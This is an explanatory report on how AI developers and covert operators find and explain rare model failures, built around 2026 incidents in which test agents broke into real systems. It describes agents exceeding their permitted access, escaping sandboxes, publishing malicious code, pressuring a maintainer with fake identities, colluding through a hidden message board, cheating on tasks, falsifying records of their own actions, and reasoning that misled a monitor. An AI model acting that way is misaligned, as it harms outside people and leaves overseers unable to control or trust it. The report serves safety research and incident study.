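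Rerunning a model helps most when the operator varies the scenario. Vaid ran experiments with 20,111 agents. In some, agents saw the same cheat by a teammate, and Vaid changed only the label saying whether it had passed. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labeled "accepted", and most copied one labeled "rejected". In another experiment, agents moved on to a new problem with no record of anyone's work. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Because the groups otherwise had the same task, Vaid could conclude that seeing the cheat caused much of the cheating, which real incidents could not show as clearly, however many were collected.

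Cheating was common in these experiments, so each comparison needed few agents. For a rare failure, the number of runs needed depends on how likely the failure is from the point where the operator starts resampling. Suppose the imaginary group goes back to the moment the website's error page appeared and finds that the model tries passwords in one of every five continuations. It can then remove one detail, such as the software name on the error page, and run 30 more continuations. If that detail were irrelevant, the chance of seeing no attempts in those 30 would be about one in 800. Testing 20 details this way takes 600 runs, or less than half a day at the group's usual pace, while waiting for ten natural failures to compare would take about five years.

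This best case for the lone operator removes much of the small-sample problem, but it requires one recorded failure to start from, a fake website realistic enough to provoke the same behavior, and a detail whose removal stops the behavior completely. If removing the detail only reduced the attempts from 20% of continuations to 10%, the group would need about 200 continuations with the detail and 200 without it to have a good chance of noticing. If the attempt occurred in only one in 300,000 continuations even when they started from the error page, the group would need about 900,000 continuations for each detail it removed.

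An experiment of this kind finds a trigger, but the model may still misbehave after the trigger is removed. Kouremetis told the models not to cheat and, in the strictest version, warned them that cheating meant automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under some of the instructions, and much of the remaining cheating had shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure. An operator that counted only web searches would have overestimated the improvement.

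## What did the AI security-test incidents of 2026 show about finding and explaining rare failures?

A simulation can measure a failure that an operator already has in mind. In the summer of 2026, several organizations learned that models they were testing had attacked real companies and people. They had not been watching for such attacks, and some of the evidence had been in their files for months.

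The tests measured how good the models were at hacking. In a typical *capture-the-flag* exercise, the tester hides a piece of secret data (the flag) on a fictional network, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Testers switch off some of the public versions' safeguards to find out the most a model can do. In these incidents, models looking for the flag or a passing score targeted systems unrelated to the exercise.

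### How one disclosure led to another

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the agents had been misbehaving for a week or more before OpenAI realized they were its own. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

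On July 23, Anthropic began searching its past tests for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model might have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found three. These incidents involved six runs, the earliest in April (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked and took data from a real company that happened to share a name with its fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public registry that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. In the sixth, an unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's system, recognized that the company was real, and stopped. Anthropic had told all three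 models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

On July 28, security staff at Britain's AISI noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems and stopped the tests within an hour. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one hacking challenge with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organizations. Nine of those runs used Mythos 5, and the other used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused.

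In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside system in January. The July search, which relied on AI agents, had missed a set of transcripts that Anthropic discovered while gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests and training. On September 9, it announced that the scan had found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

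All four took place in test environments from one contractor, Irregular. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* cites the outlet's earlier report of three breaches at three laboratories that shared a vendor, and mentions that a Meta model also hacked a real company during a safety test. But this kind of failure can happen without a contractor, since AISI used its own research environment and OpenAI's agents escaped from OpenAI's own systems.

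### Records that nobody had read

No one examined the transcript of the January incident for about seven months. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, by automated means and after the fact. Sampling is much less likely to catch rare failures than common ones. If reviewers check 1% of transcripts at random, they have about a 6% chance of picking at least one of six bad runs. For a 95% chance, they would have to check 39%.

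Once Anthropic knew what to look for, it found three incidents in a day. OpenAI's disclosure contained no information about Claude, but it suggested a question Anthropic could check in its own records, whether any model had reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed. None of the three organizations affected in the July incidents had raised the alarm, and the two that Anthropic had reached by the time it published had not detected the intrusion.

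In May 2026, METR published a report on 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments. According to The Decoder, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all contributed models and private information to the report. So Anthropic already had a pooled record of similar failures, but it began its search only after a break-in at a well-known company.

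A search can also fail by looking in the wrong place, as the July search did. The later scan was much broader. It first filtered 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, which left 9.2 million for Claude to review. The scan found the four known incidents again, but that is only modest evidence that it works. A scan that caught half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the people who designed this one already knew what those four looked like. The scan would also miss a serious failure that left no sign of internet access.

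The failure seems to have been rare mainly because the conditions for it were rare. Seven bad runs in the 481 million scanned is about one in 69 million, but 98% of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the failure could hardly have occurred in them. The rate was one in 23,500 in the 141,006 runs of the first search. It was nine in 43 for Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, where internet access was open and the task was hard. An operator that relied on the overall rate could badly underestimate the risk when it gave the model a different kind of work.

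Automated review of every transcript might not have been enough to find all the incidents. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on them and found that it would probably have missed the most serious one, which involved Mythos 5. The monitor, itself a language model, flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted Mythos 5's written statements that its targets were simulated. When it judged the actions without the written reasoning, it flagged about half.

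### A changed explanation

On July 30, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the test setup, calling them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software around a model, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting its limits. Anthropic's models had been told they had no internet access, so they mistook real systems for parts of the exercise.

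By September 9 Anthropic had changed its mind and now saw two alignment problems. One was *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other was *recklessness*, a willingness to risk harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. It had relied on the models' written reasoning because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and that evidence was the easiest to use.

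The July explanation fits Starbuck's observation that people facing a rare event tend to blame outside interference. It was also partly correct. Anthropic still thinks that sealing the test environments would have prevented all of the incidents. But sealing them does not show what the same models might do with a legitimate internet connection, as AISI found.

Part of the new evidence came from showing separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of each action in the incident, one at a time and out of context. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such signs in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions. For 72%, it described the results as part of the simulation, and for the rest it didn't address whether the system was real. The model could therefore tell real systems from simulated ones, but something about the long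 task changed how it read the evidence.

### Changing one detail at a time

Anthropic also edited what Mythos 5 had just seen at chosen points in the transcripts, then resampled the model's response. If the model had acted as it did only because it mistook the internet for a simulation, making its surroundings look more real should have restrained it.

When the model was about to commit to publishing the package, adding signs that the target was real raised the share of continuations that acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but the share that went ahead stayed at about 45%. The model abandoned its original route every time only when the edited text stated explicitly that the model was connected to a live system on the public internet. In that case, 22% of continuations still looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

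Opus 4.7 responded to different changes. It had written during the incident that the company was real, and when given extra proof of this, it still interacted with the company's systems in 67% of continuations, compared with 69% without the proof. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, nearly all of it limited to reading, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. The two models did similar kinds of harm, but a change that would have stopped one did not stop the other. An investigator who pooled their transcripts to look for a shared cause could have missed this difference.

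In July, Anthropic noted that the research model, the newest of the three, was the one that stopped on its own. It cautiously described this as consistent with more advanced models behaving better. But when researchers later resampled from the moment the model recognized a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations, so the encouraging result in July had been largely luck.

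The model might still have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, its chance of stopping within 100 actions would be 43%. If a model that continues once is likely to keep continuing, the chance would be much lower. Anthropic does not know which assumption is more accurate.

These experiments have other limitations. The edits and simulated replies do not perfectly reproduce the original environment. Each continuation also begins partway through a run that has already gone wrong, so the model may be carrying on in the same direction. Some evidence for this is that Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the task's limits came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Finally, AI graders classified most of the results. Anthropic is therefore more confident in the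 differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

Anthropic still trusts the models' written reasoning and their answers to questions more than it trusts resampling, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. But that experience did not prevent the mistake in July, which resampling helped correct.

### Staging the failure again

Anthropic simulated the whole situation so that the test would not start from a transcript that had already gone wrong. An AI auditor acted as the environment and gave each model a hacking task that the model could solve only by exceeding its permitted limits. Researchers counted how often the model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models.

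Mythos 5 stands out, but the results do not show steady progress, since four older or smaller models scored between 12% and 27%, lower than the two newest. Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact order because it depends on how the auditor behaves. The auditor also tries to provoke bad behavior, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give. Nobody knows how often similar conditions occur in ordinary use.

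A more basic difficulty is that a simulation can't easily distinguish a model that correctly recognizes a harmless test from one that would convince itself of the same thing on the real internet. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully only after correctly writing that their surroundings were simulated. The models that wrote this in the real incidents were mistaken.

AISI simulated its incident and found that asking the model directly reduced this problem. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people were simulated. They found similar results in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 was particularly prone to both.

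This supports Anthropic's September explanation, because a second organization reached a similar conclusion from a different incident. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both organizations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree on whether its successors behave better because of improved training or because they recognize evaluations. Months of work with full transcripts have not settled this question, which matters a great deal for safety.

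### Looking for the cause in training

Resampling showed what could stop the models at a given moment. To find out why they reasoned this way, Anthropic looked at how it had trained them, but found no single root cause.

Anthropic's leading hypothesis was that training had rewarded biased reasoning. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score, so a flawed task can teach the model to cheat. Anthropic's classifiers found mild forms of biased reasoning in about 2% to 4% of training attempts. If training was rewarding this reasoning, the rate should have risen as training went on, but it did not. In about one attempt in 4,000, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behavior by saying that the setting was simulated. Most training tasks are simulated, so the model may have learned to assume this whenever it was unsure.

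Another experiment showed that cheating in training can lead to serious attacks. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 on flawed tasks and put it in a simplified copy of the Hugging Face incident. This version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight of Anthropic's other models never did. The models in the real incidents were trained differently, so the experiment doesn't show that cheating in training caused those incidents.

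The best evidence of a contributing cause concerns a choice Anthropic made before releasing Mythos 5. It had trained two versions, only one of which practiced on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, where the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version, which employees found more usable. That version had done slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs.

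Anthropic now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and gave it a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, the copy's average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, while the released version scored 4.1. The earlier tests had shown an effect in the same direction, but it was too small to distinguish from chance.

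### Outside investigators at OpenAI

OpenAI invited three outsiders to study the Hugging Face incident. Two were from METR, and the third, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, was working under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

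METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an incident much larger than any of Anthropic's. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark, intending them to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they worked together on general ways to get a passing score anyway. They wrote that the attack was outside their task, but that helping the group was useful.

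The investigation also changed the explanation for the break-in. OpenAI had reported that the agents wanted to steal answers to the benchmark, but the investigators concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had inferred from a research paper that there was a check on how they had obtained their answers, and they were worried about it. They put enormous effort into this problem, but as far as METR knows, OpenAI had never installed such a check.

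More data helped the investigators correct some of their mistakes. For the first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set. On the third visit, the investigators learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent that had organized much of the work. METR says the extra visits led it to expand and revise the report significantly.

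Even the fuller record was not entirely reliable, because agents had falsified the record of their own actions in at least 7% of the transcripts. The cases the investigators found were small and obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. The transcripts were also far too long to read, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to AI agents. These agents made errors, and in one case overlooked a large amount of data for some time. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

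The agreement with OpenAI excluded some of the most important questions from the investigation, including how training had produced the behavior, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, two months before the attack, but the agreement excluded this too. The investigators could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, so they could not resample its decisions as Anthropic had done with Claude.

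OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR depends on companies granting access voluntarily, and it acknowledges that it did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in future. This affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions, although METR stands by its findings.

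METR wants much more access in future investigations. According to The Decoder, METR proposes that companies keep systematic records of incidents and that independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. Investigators should be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behavior in similar situations, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they could also have models retrained without certain data to see whether the behavior disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

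METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closer to this. It gives METR wide access to transcripts, including ones from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. The first term was eight weeks and could be extended, and METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR released in October, covers a different subject. It relied only on an internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication.

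### What the cases have in common

Comparing the incidents suggests a cause that would be hard to see in any one of them.

| Incident | How the model reached the internet | Problem with the task | How the operator found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Agents escaped | Many tasks were impossible | Realized at least a week after it began |
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | Open by mistake | Model accidentally cut off its own target | Gathered records for METR |
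| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Open by mistake | Model could not find the flag | Searched after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic, research model | Open by mistake | Target shut down partway through | Searched after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Open by mistake | None known | Searched after OpenAI's disclosure |
| AISI, July | Open on purpose | Some instructions wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed | Own security monitoring |

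In at least five of the six incidents, some of the agents were stuck. This suggests a link between being stuck and attacking, but six incidents is a small sample, and being stuck is clearly not enough to cause an attack. Around 30% to 40% of the tasks in OpenAI's benchmark may have been impossible, which implies that thousands of agents were stuck, but only about 1,200 used the message board. AISI also found that some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed, so being stuck is not necessary either.

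Counting each run as a separate case would make the evidence look stronger than it is. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face influenced one another, so they count as one case. In AISI's tests, later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. The four runs of Opus 4.7 all attacked the same company.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic resampled the research model with instructions that let it give up without penalty if the environment had failed. It gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to quit eight times, but a software fault prevented it. For these two models, at least, the danger seems to have come from having an impossible task and no way out. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm that every task is solvable before they begin.

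### A large developer missed them too

Anthropic overlooked seven bad runs for up to seven months, even though it had hundreds of millions of transcripts. This counts against the argument that a lone operator's main problem is too little exposure. Anthropic's models had already failed and the records were available, but the company was not looking, so more runs would not have helped.

A smaller operator might have an advantage in noticing failures. AISI had only 122 runs, and it noticed the problem within three days of the first unauthorized action through general security monitoring rather than a warning from another laboratory. The imaginary group with 300,000 transcripts could afford to have a monitor check all of them, though that monitor might be as easy to mislead as Anthropic's.

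But outside contact helped Anthropic twice. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the first search, and while preparing records for METR, Anthropic found the transcripts that search had missed. Anthropic might eventually have found the incidents by improving its own monitoring, but it is unclear how much longer that would have taken. The January incident had already gone unnoticed for half a year when OpenAI published its disclosure.

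Anthropic then learned a good deal from just three incidents, mostly on its own, by resampling its models. This is some evidence that an isolated operator could do the same. However, Anthropic's best evidence about the problem's origin came from retraining a partly trained copy of Mythos 5, which a thief who took only the finished weights would not have.

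## What would someone running a stolen model in secret be unable to learn?

No researcher has watched a thief learn from a stolen frontier model, so any answer has to rest on analogies with airlines, nuclear plants and AI developers, which differ from a thief in important ways. Anyone with a model's weights can try to replay a failure thousands of times, which an airline can't do with a crash. Airlines also want to avoid hurting people, while a thief may care about a failure only if it spoils the job or attracts attention.

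There seems to be no public record of anyone secretly running stolen frontier weights, though a skilled thief would leave little evidence. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports a fairly close case. In April 2026, members of a private online forum began using Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced a limited test release. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group found the model by combining that person's login details with information from another company's data breach. They used the model regularly, but nobody has reported that they copied it.

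The forum members reportedly avoided offensive hacking tasks so they wouldn't be detected. An operator with its own copy could enter any prompt, but it would still have to avoid tasks that might reveal it to outsiders. It would therefore learn mostly how the model behaves on work that doesn't attract attention.

### Twenty months or ninety seconds

The imaginary group with the stolen model runs it about 50,000 times a month. If the model has a dangerous behavior that occurs once in a million runs, the group should expect to see it once every 20 months. In a service that handled a billion runs a day, it would occur about 1,000 times a day.

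Twenty months is only the average wait for a case, and the group would need five years for a 95% chance of seeing one. The service would collect ten cases to compare in a quarter of an hour. The group would need more than 16 years on average, and the model would be obsolete long before then.

The service can also manage with poor monitoring. If it notices only one in 1,000 of these failures, it still finds about one a day. The group, however, has less trouble with false alarms. A monitor that wrongly flags one harmless run in 10,000 would give the service 100,000 false alarms a day and the group five a month, few enough for one person to read in full.

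A model may well have many rare problems. Suppose it has 100 dangerous behaviors, each occurring once in a million runs. The group would have about 60 failures a year. On average, it would see 45 of the 100 behaviors at least once, but only two or three of them at least three times. It would know that its model was dangerous, but it could explain almost none of the failures by comparing cases. It would have to resample from single transcripts and hope that each failure was easy to reproduce.

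### What the weights leave out

Developers' confidence in a model comes partly from knowing how they trained it. For its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.5 the details of its reinforcement learning tasks, including the code, and asked the model to rate from 0 to 100 how likely each task was to encourage seeking power or broad influence. No task scored above 18. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) adds that the scan failed on 4% of the tasks, which people then checked.

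A thief who suspects that training taught the model a bad habit can't search the training tasks for the source, because the weights contain no list of them. Even a developer with the training records may not find the source. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to acquire access keys for software services, and Anthropic told METR that this tendency had no clear source.

A developer also has transcripts from earlier models. When another company discloses a new kind of failure, the developer can search hundreds of millions of past runs for it, as Anthropic did in 2026, while the group has only 300,000 to search.

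METR recommends using several different models for important reviews, because one model might miss something or collude with the model it is checking. By February, Anthropic had a supervisor based on Claude Opus 4.5 checking some of the work that AI agents did for its employees. The supervisor flagged about 10,000 items a week, and another model screened out common false alarms. The group could use a freely available model as a second monitor, but to use a stronger commercial one, it would have to send its transcripts to another company.

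Developers' safeguards have flaws too. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic's employees are another source of warnings. They use a new model for many kinds of work and report surprising behavior to colleagues, especially in its first few days. A handful of people who all want the same thing from a model will try it on a much narrower range of tasks.

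A thief also misses any fixes the developer makes later. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that appeared when staff used a model built for long tasks. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not caught them, so the company paused access and used the failures to build new tests. Someone who had copied the model before the pause could have kept using a version that OpenAI had stopped using.

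Anthropic's audits before release also did not find misalignment as severe as its models showed in the 2026 incidents. The company has since added tests for that behavior, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, and built a classifier to detect problems during training. A thief can read about these changes and imitate some of the tests, but would have to do any retraining alone.

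Reports from people the model has harmed are the hardest source of information for the group to replace. Anthropic expects to learn about a significant share of the most serious incidents indirectly from affected users, even where it has no monitoring. Users can report a bad answer in the app, send an email or complain on social media. If the group's model damages a website, the owner has nobody to write to and may call the police instead, so the group might first learn of the failure from investigators.

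Even a developer that anyone can contact can't rely on such notice, since no victim alerted Anthropic to its 2026 incidents.

### Weeks of public use

In March 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. METR said it was more confident in this because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic demonstration of new abilities.

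Public use helped partly because Anthropic had little evidence of its own about the model's abilities. It had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom concluded that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Five had first answered that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers when Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. Members of the public who are trying to get as much as they can out of a model don't face that pressure.

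Heavy public use can also put a limit on how often a model fails catastrophically. Suppose people run a new model ten million times a day for 30 days and nobody reports a catastrophe. If the world would hear about every catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on the rate is one in 100 million runs. If it would hear about only one catastrophe in 100, the bound is one in a million runs. The group would need five years of its own runs without a catastrophe to establish even this weaker bound, and it would have to be sure of recognizing every catastrophe.

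An absence of reported incidents is still weaker evidence than it looks. When METR published its review, nobody had noticed the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6. The break-in happened in a test rather than in public use, so it did not contradict METR's statement. Anthropic also acknowledges that a misaligned model could in principle behave well for months to avoid detection, though it considers this very unlikely for current models.

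A group that steals a model millions of people already use can learn about its own copy from their experience, if it gives the copy the same kinds of work. If the model is unreleased, the group has no public experience to draw on.

Developers have this problem with their own internal models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers an unreleased model called Model 2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, speculates that the company kept it back because it was specialized for internal work or too dangerous to release. Because the public hasn't used Model 2, Anthropic relies partly on its experience with earlier models. It said in February that this argument works only if an earlier model had similar training, was not dramatically less capable, and had a good record in use that the company could observe closely. A thief could read Anthropic's conclusion about the earlier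 models but could not check the records behind it.

### Outsiders who can look inside

METR endorsed Anthropic's conclusion in its March review. It also asked more than two dozen questions, and Anthropic revised its report in response. METR then dropped eight of its objections, two of which it had considered significant. The review also listed misbehavior that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught. For example, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs on one set of long programming tasks.

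Reviewers can also reach a different conclusion from the same evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and extensive unpublished data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

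In October 2026, Anthropic began letting outside reviewers work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Outsiders can instead read the material and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees now have access similar to that of Anthropic's staff. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto what they publish. It can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

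Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the advantages of embedding evaluators in a company. They can watch a model develop during training, talk to employees and look for blind spots.

OpenAI announced a more limited program in November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organizations. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models as they work. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them and whether training encourages this.

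The fourth organization, Transluce, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI will decide whether to grant requests for more access and can ask Transluce to remove non-public information from its report. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so someone who stole one of those models would learn nothing about it from the report.

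Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot program as much more restrictive than that. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that it falls short of the promise, but welcomes the program and the choice of evaluators.

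It is too early to know how much embedded evaluators will help explain rare failures. Transluce's six weeks were not due to begin until early December. The best evidence so far, which is indirect, is that Anthropic found the January break-in while gathering transcripts for METR.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants access to models during development, so it has an interest in the argument. If the argument is right, a thief with only the finished weights could do only the kind of testing that Apollo considers inadequate.

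A covert operator would have to reveal the theft to any outsider it asked to review its work. It could probably pay someone to help, but it could not let that person publish criticism without giving up its secrecy.

### Reasons to doubt the disadvantage

An operator with fewer runs also causes fewer failures. A behavior that occurs once in a million runs would happen about 30,000 times a month at the large service and once every 20 months in the group. Each of the group's failures would have to be 600,000 times as harmful for the group to do as much total damage. So for most rare behaviors, the group may have little reason to care that it can't learn the cause.

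This is less reassuring if the group's runs are more dangerous than average. People who steal a model may want it for work its developer would block, and the weights don't come with the developer's monitoring. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that its usual cybersecurity safeguards were off in AISI's tests, where Mythos 5's unauthorized actions were common. If the group's work resembled those tests, the group would see failures on its first day. It would still see too few failures that are both rare and severe to find their causes, and the first one might cause irreversible harm or expose the group.

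A government could run a stolen model much more often than a criminal group and hire experts to study it. With a million runs a month, it would expect to see the once-in-a-million behavior about once a month. But secret programs often let people see only what they need for their own work. If the government split those runs among 20 teams that couldn't read one another's incident records, each team would have 50,000 runs a month, the same as the imaginary group. The Soviet Union had this problem when one ministry kept the files on the Leningrad reactor accident from another.

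The government could avoid this by letting one office read every team's records. A government that could steal weights might also steal the developer's incident reports, which would be much smaller files. It would still lack people who remembered how the developer trained the model, unless it recruited some of them.

Any covert operator can rerun its model and read what others publish. This is the best reply to the argument that a lone operator sees too few failures to find their causes, because published reviews contain a lot of information. METR judged that the passages Anthropic removed from the public version of its report on Opus 4.6 had little influence on METR's conclusions, so a thief who read only the public version would miss little about the overall risk. The unpublished details could matter more to someone investigating a particular failure, and Anthropic withholds some information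 specifically to keep it from malicious actors.

Published findings also describe the model as its developer runs it. METR wanted Anthropic's assessment to state its assumption that no other major developer was using Claude at scale with possibly weaker safeguards. A thief may well have weaker safeguards and may also change the model, for example by retraining it to refuse fewer requests. In its February report, Anthropic separately assessed a version of Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals. The training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests might also help stop it from guessing passwords, so removing the refusals could cause failures that no published report describes.

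By running the original and the changed model side by side, the group would quickly find a new failure that happened once in 100 runs. But if the change doubled the rate of a once-in-a-million behavior, the group would need about 24 million runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need that many simulated runs, all realistic enough to trust, for every change it made.

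### Three operators compared

The table compares a secret state program, a small criminal group and a developer that works with outsiders. The entries are judgments based on evidence from other industries and from AI developers, since nobody has studied the first two in operation.

| Operator | Seeing a rare failure | Recognizing it | Explaining it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open developer | Very likely, because the public uses its models so much | Uneven: it has many monitors and hears from outsiders, but has too many transcripts to read | Best placed: it has training records, earlier models and outside reviewers, but may still find no single cause |
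| Secret state program | Likely if it runs the model often, less so within each separate team | Depends on skilled staff and on whether teams can share what they notice | Can resample and retrain the model, but lacks the developer's training history unless it steals that too |
| Small criminal group | Unlikely in real use, though simulation may reveal failures it knows to look for | Can check every transcript, but hears little from the people it harms | Can resample a failure that is easy to reproduce, but has few cases to compare and little help |

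The state program has the most room to improve, because its teams could share incident records with each other without revealing anything to outsiders. The criminal group has no large store of unread records to draw on. Its easiest improvement would be to use an unmodified model that the public already uses and follow what the developer and outside researchers publish about it. It would then learn from other people's experience, but only while its own work resembled theirs.
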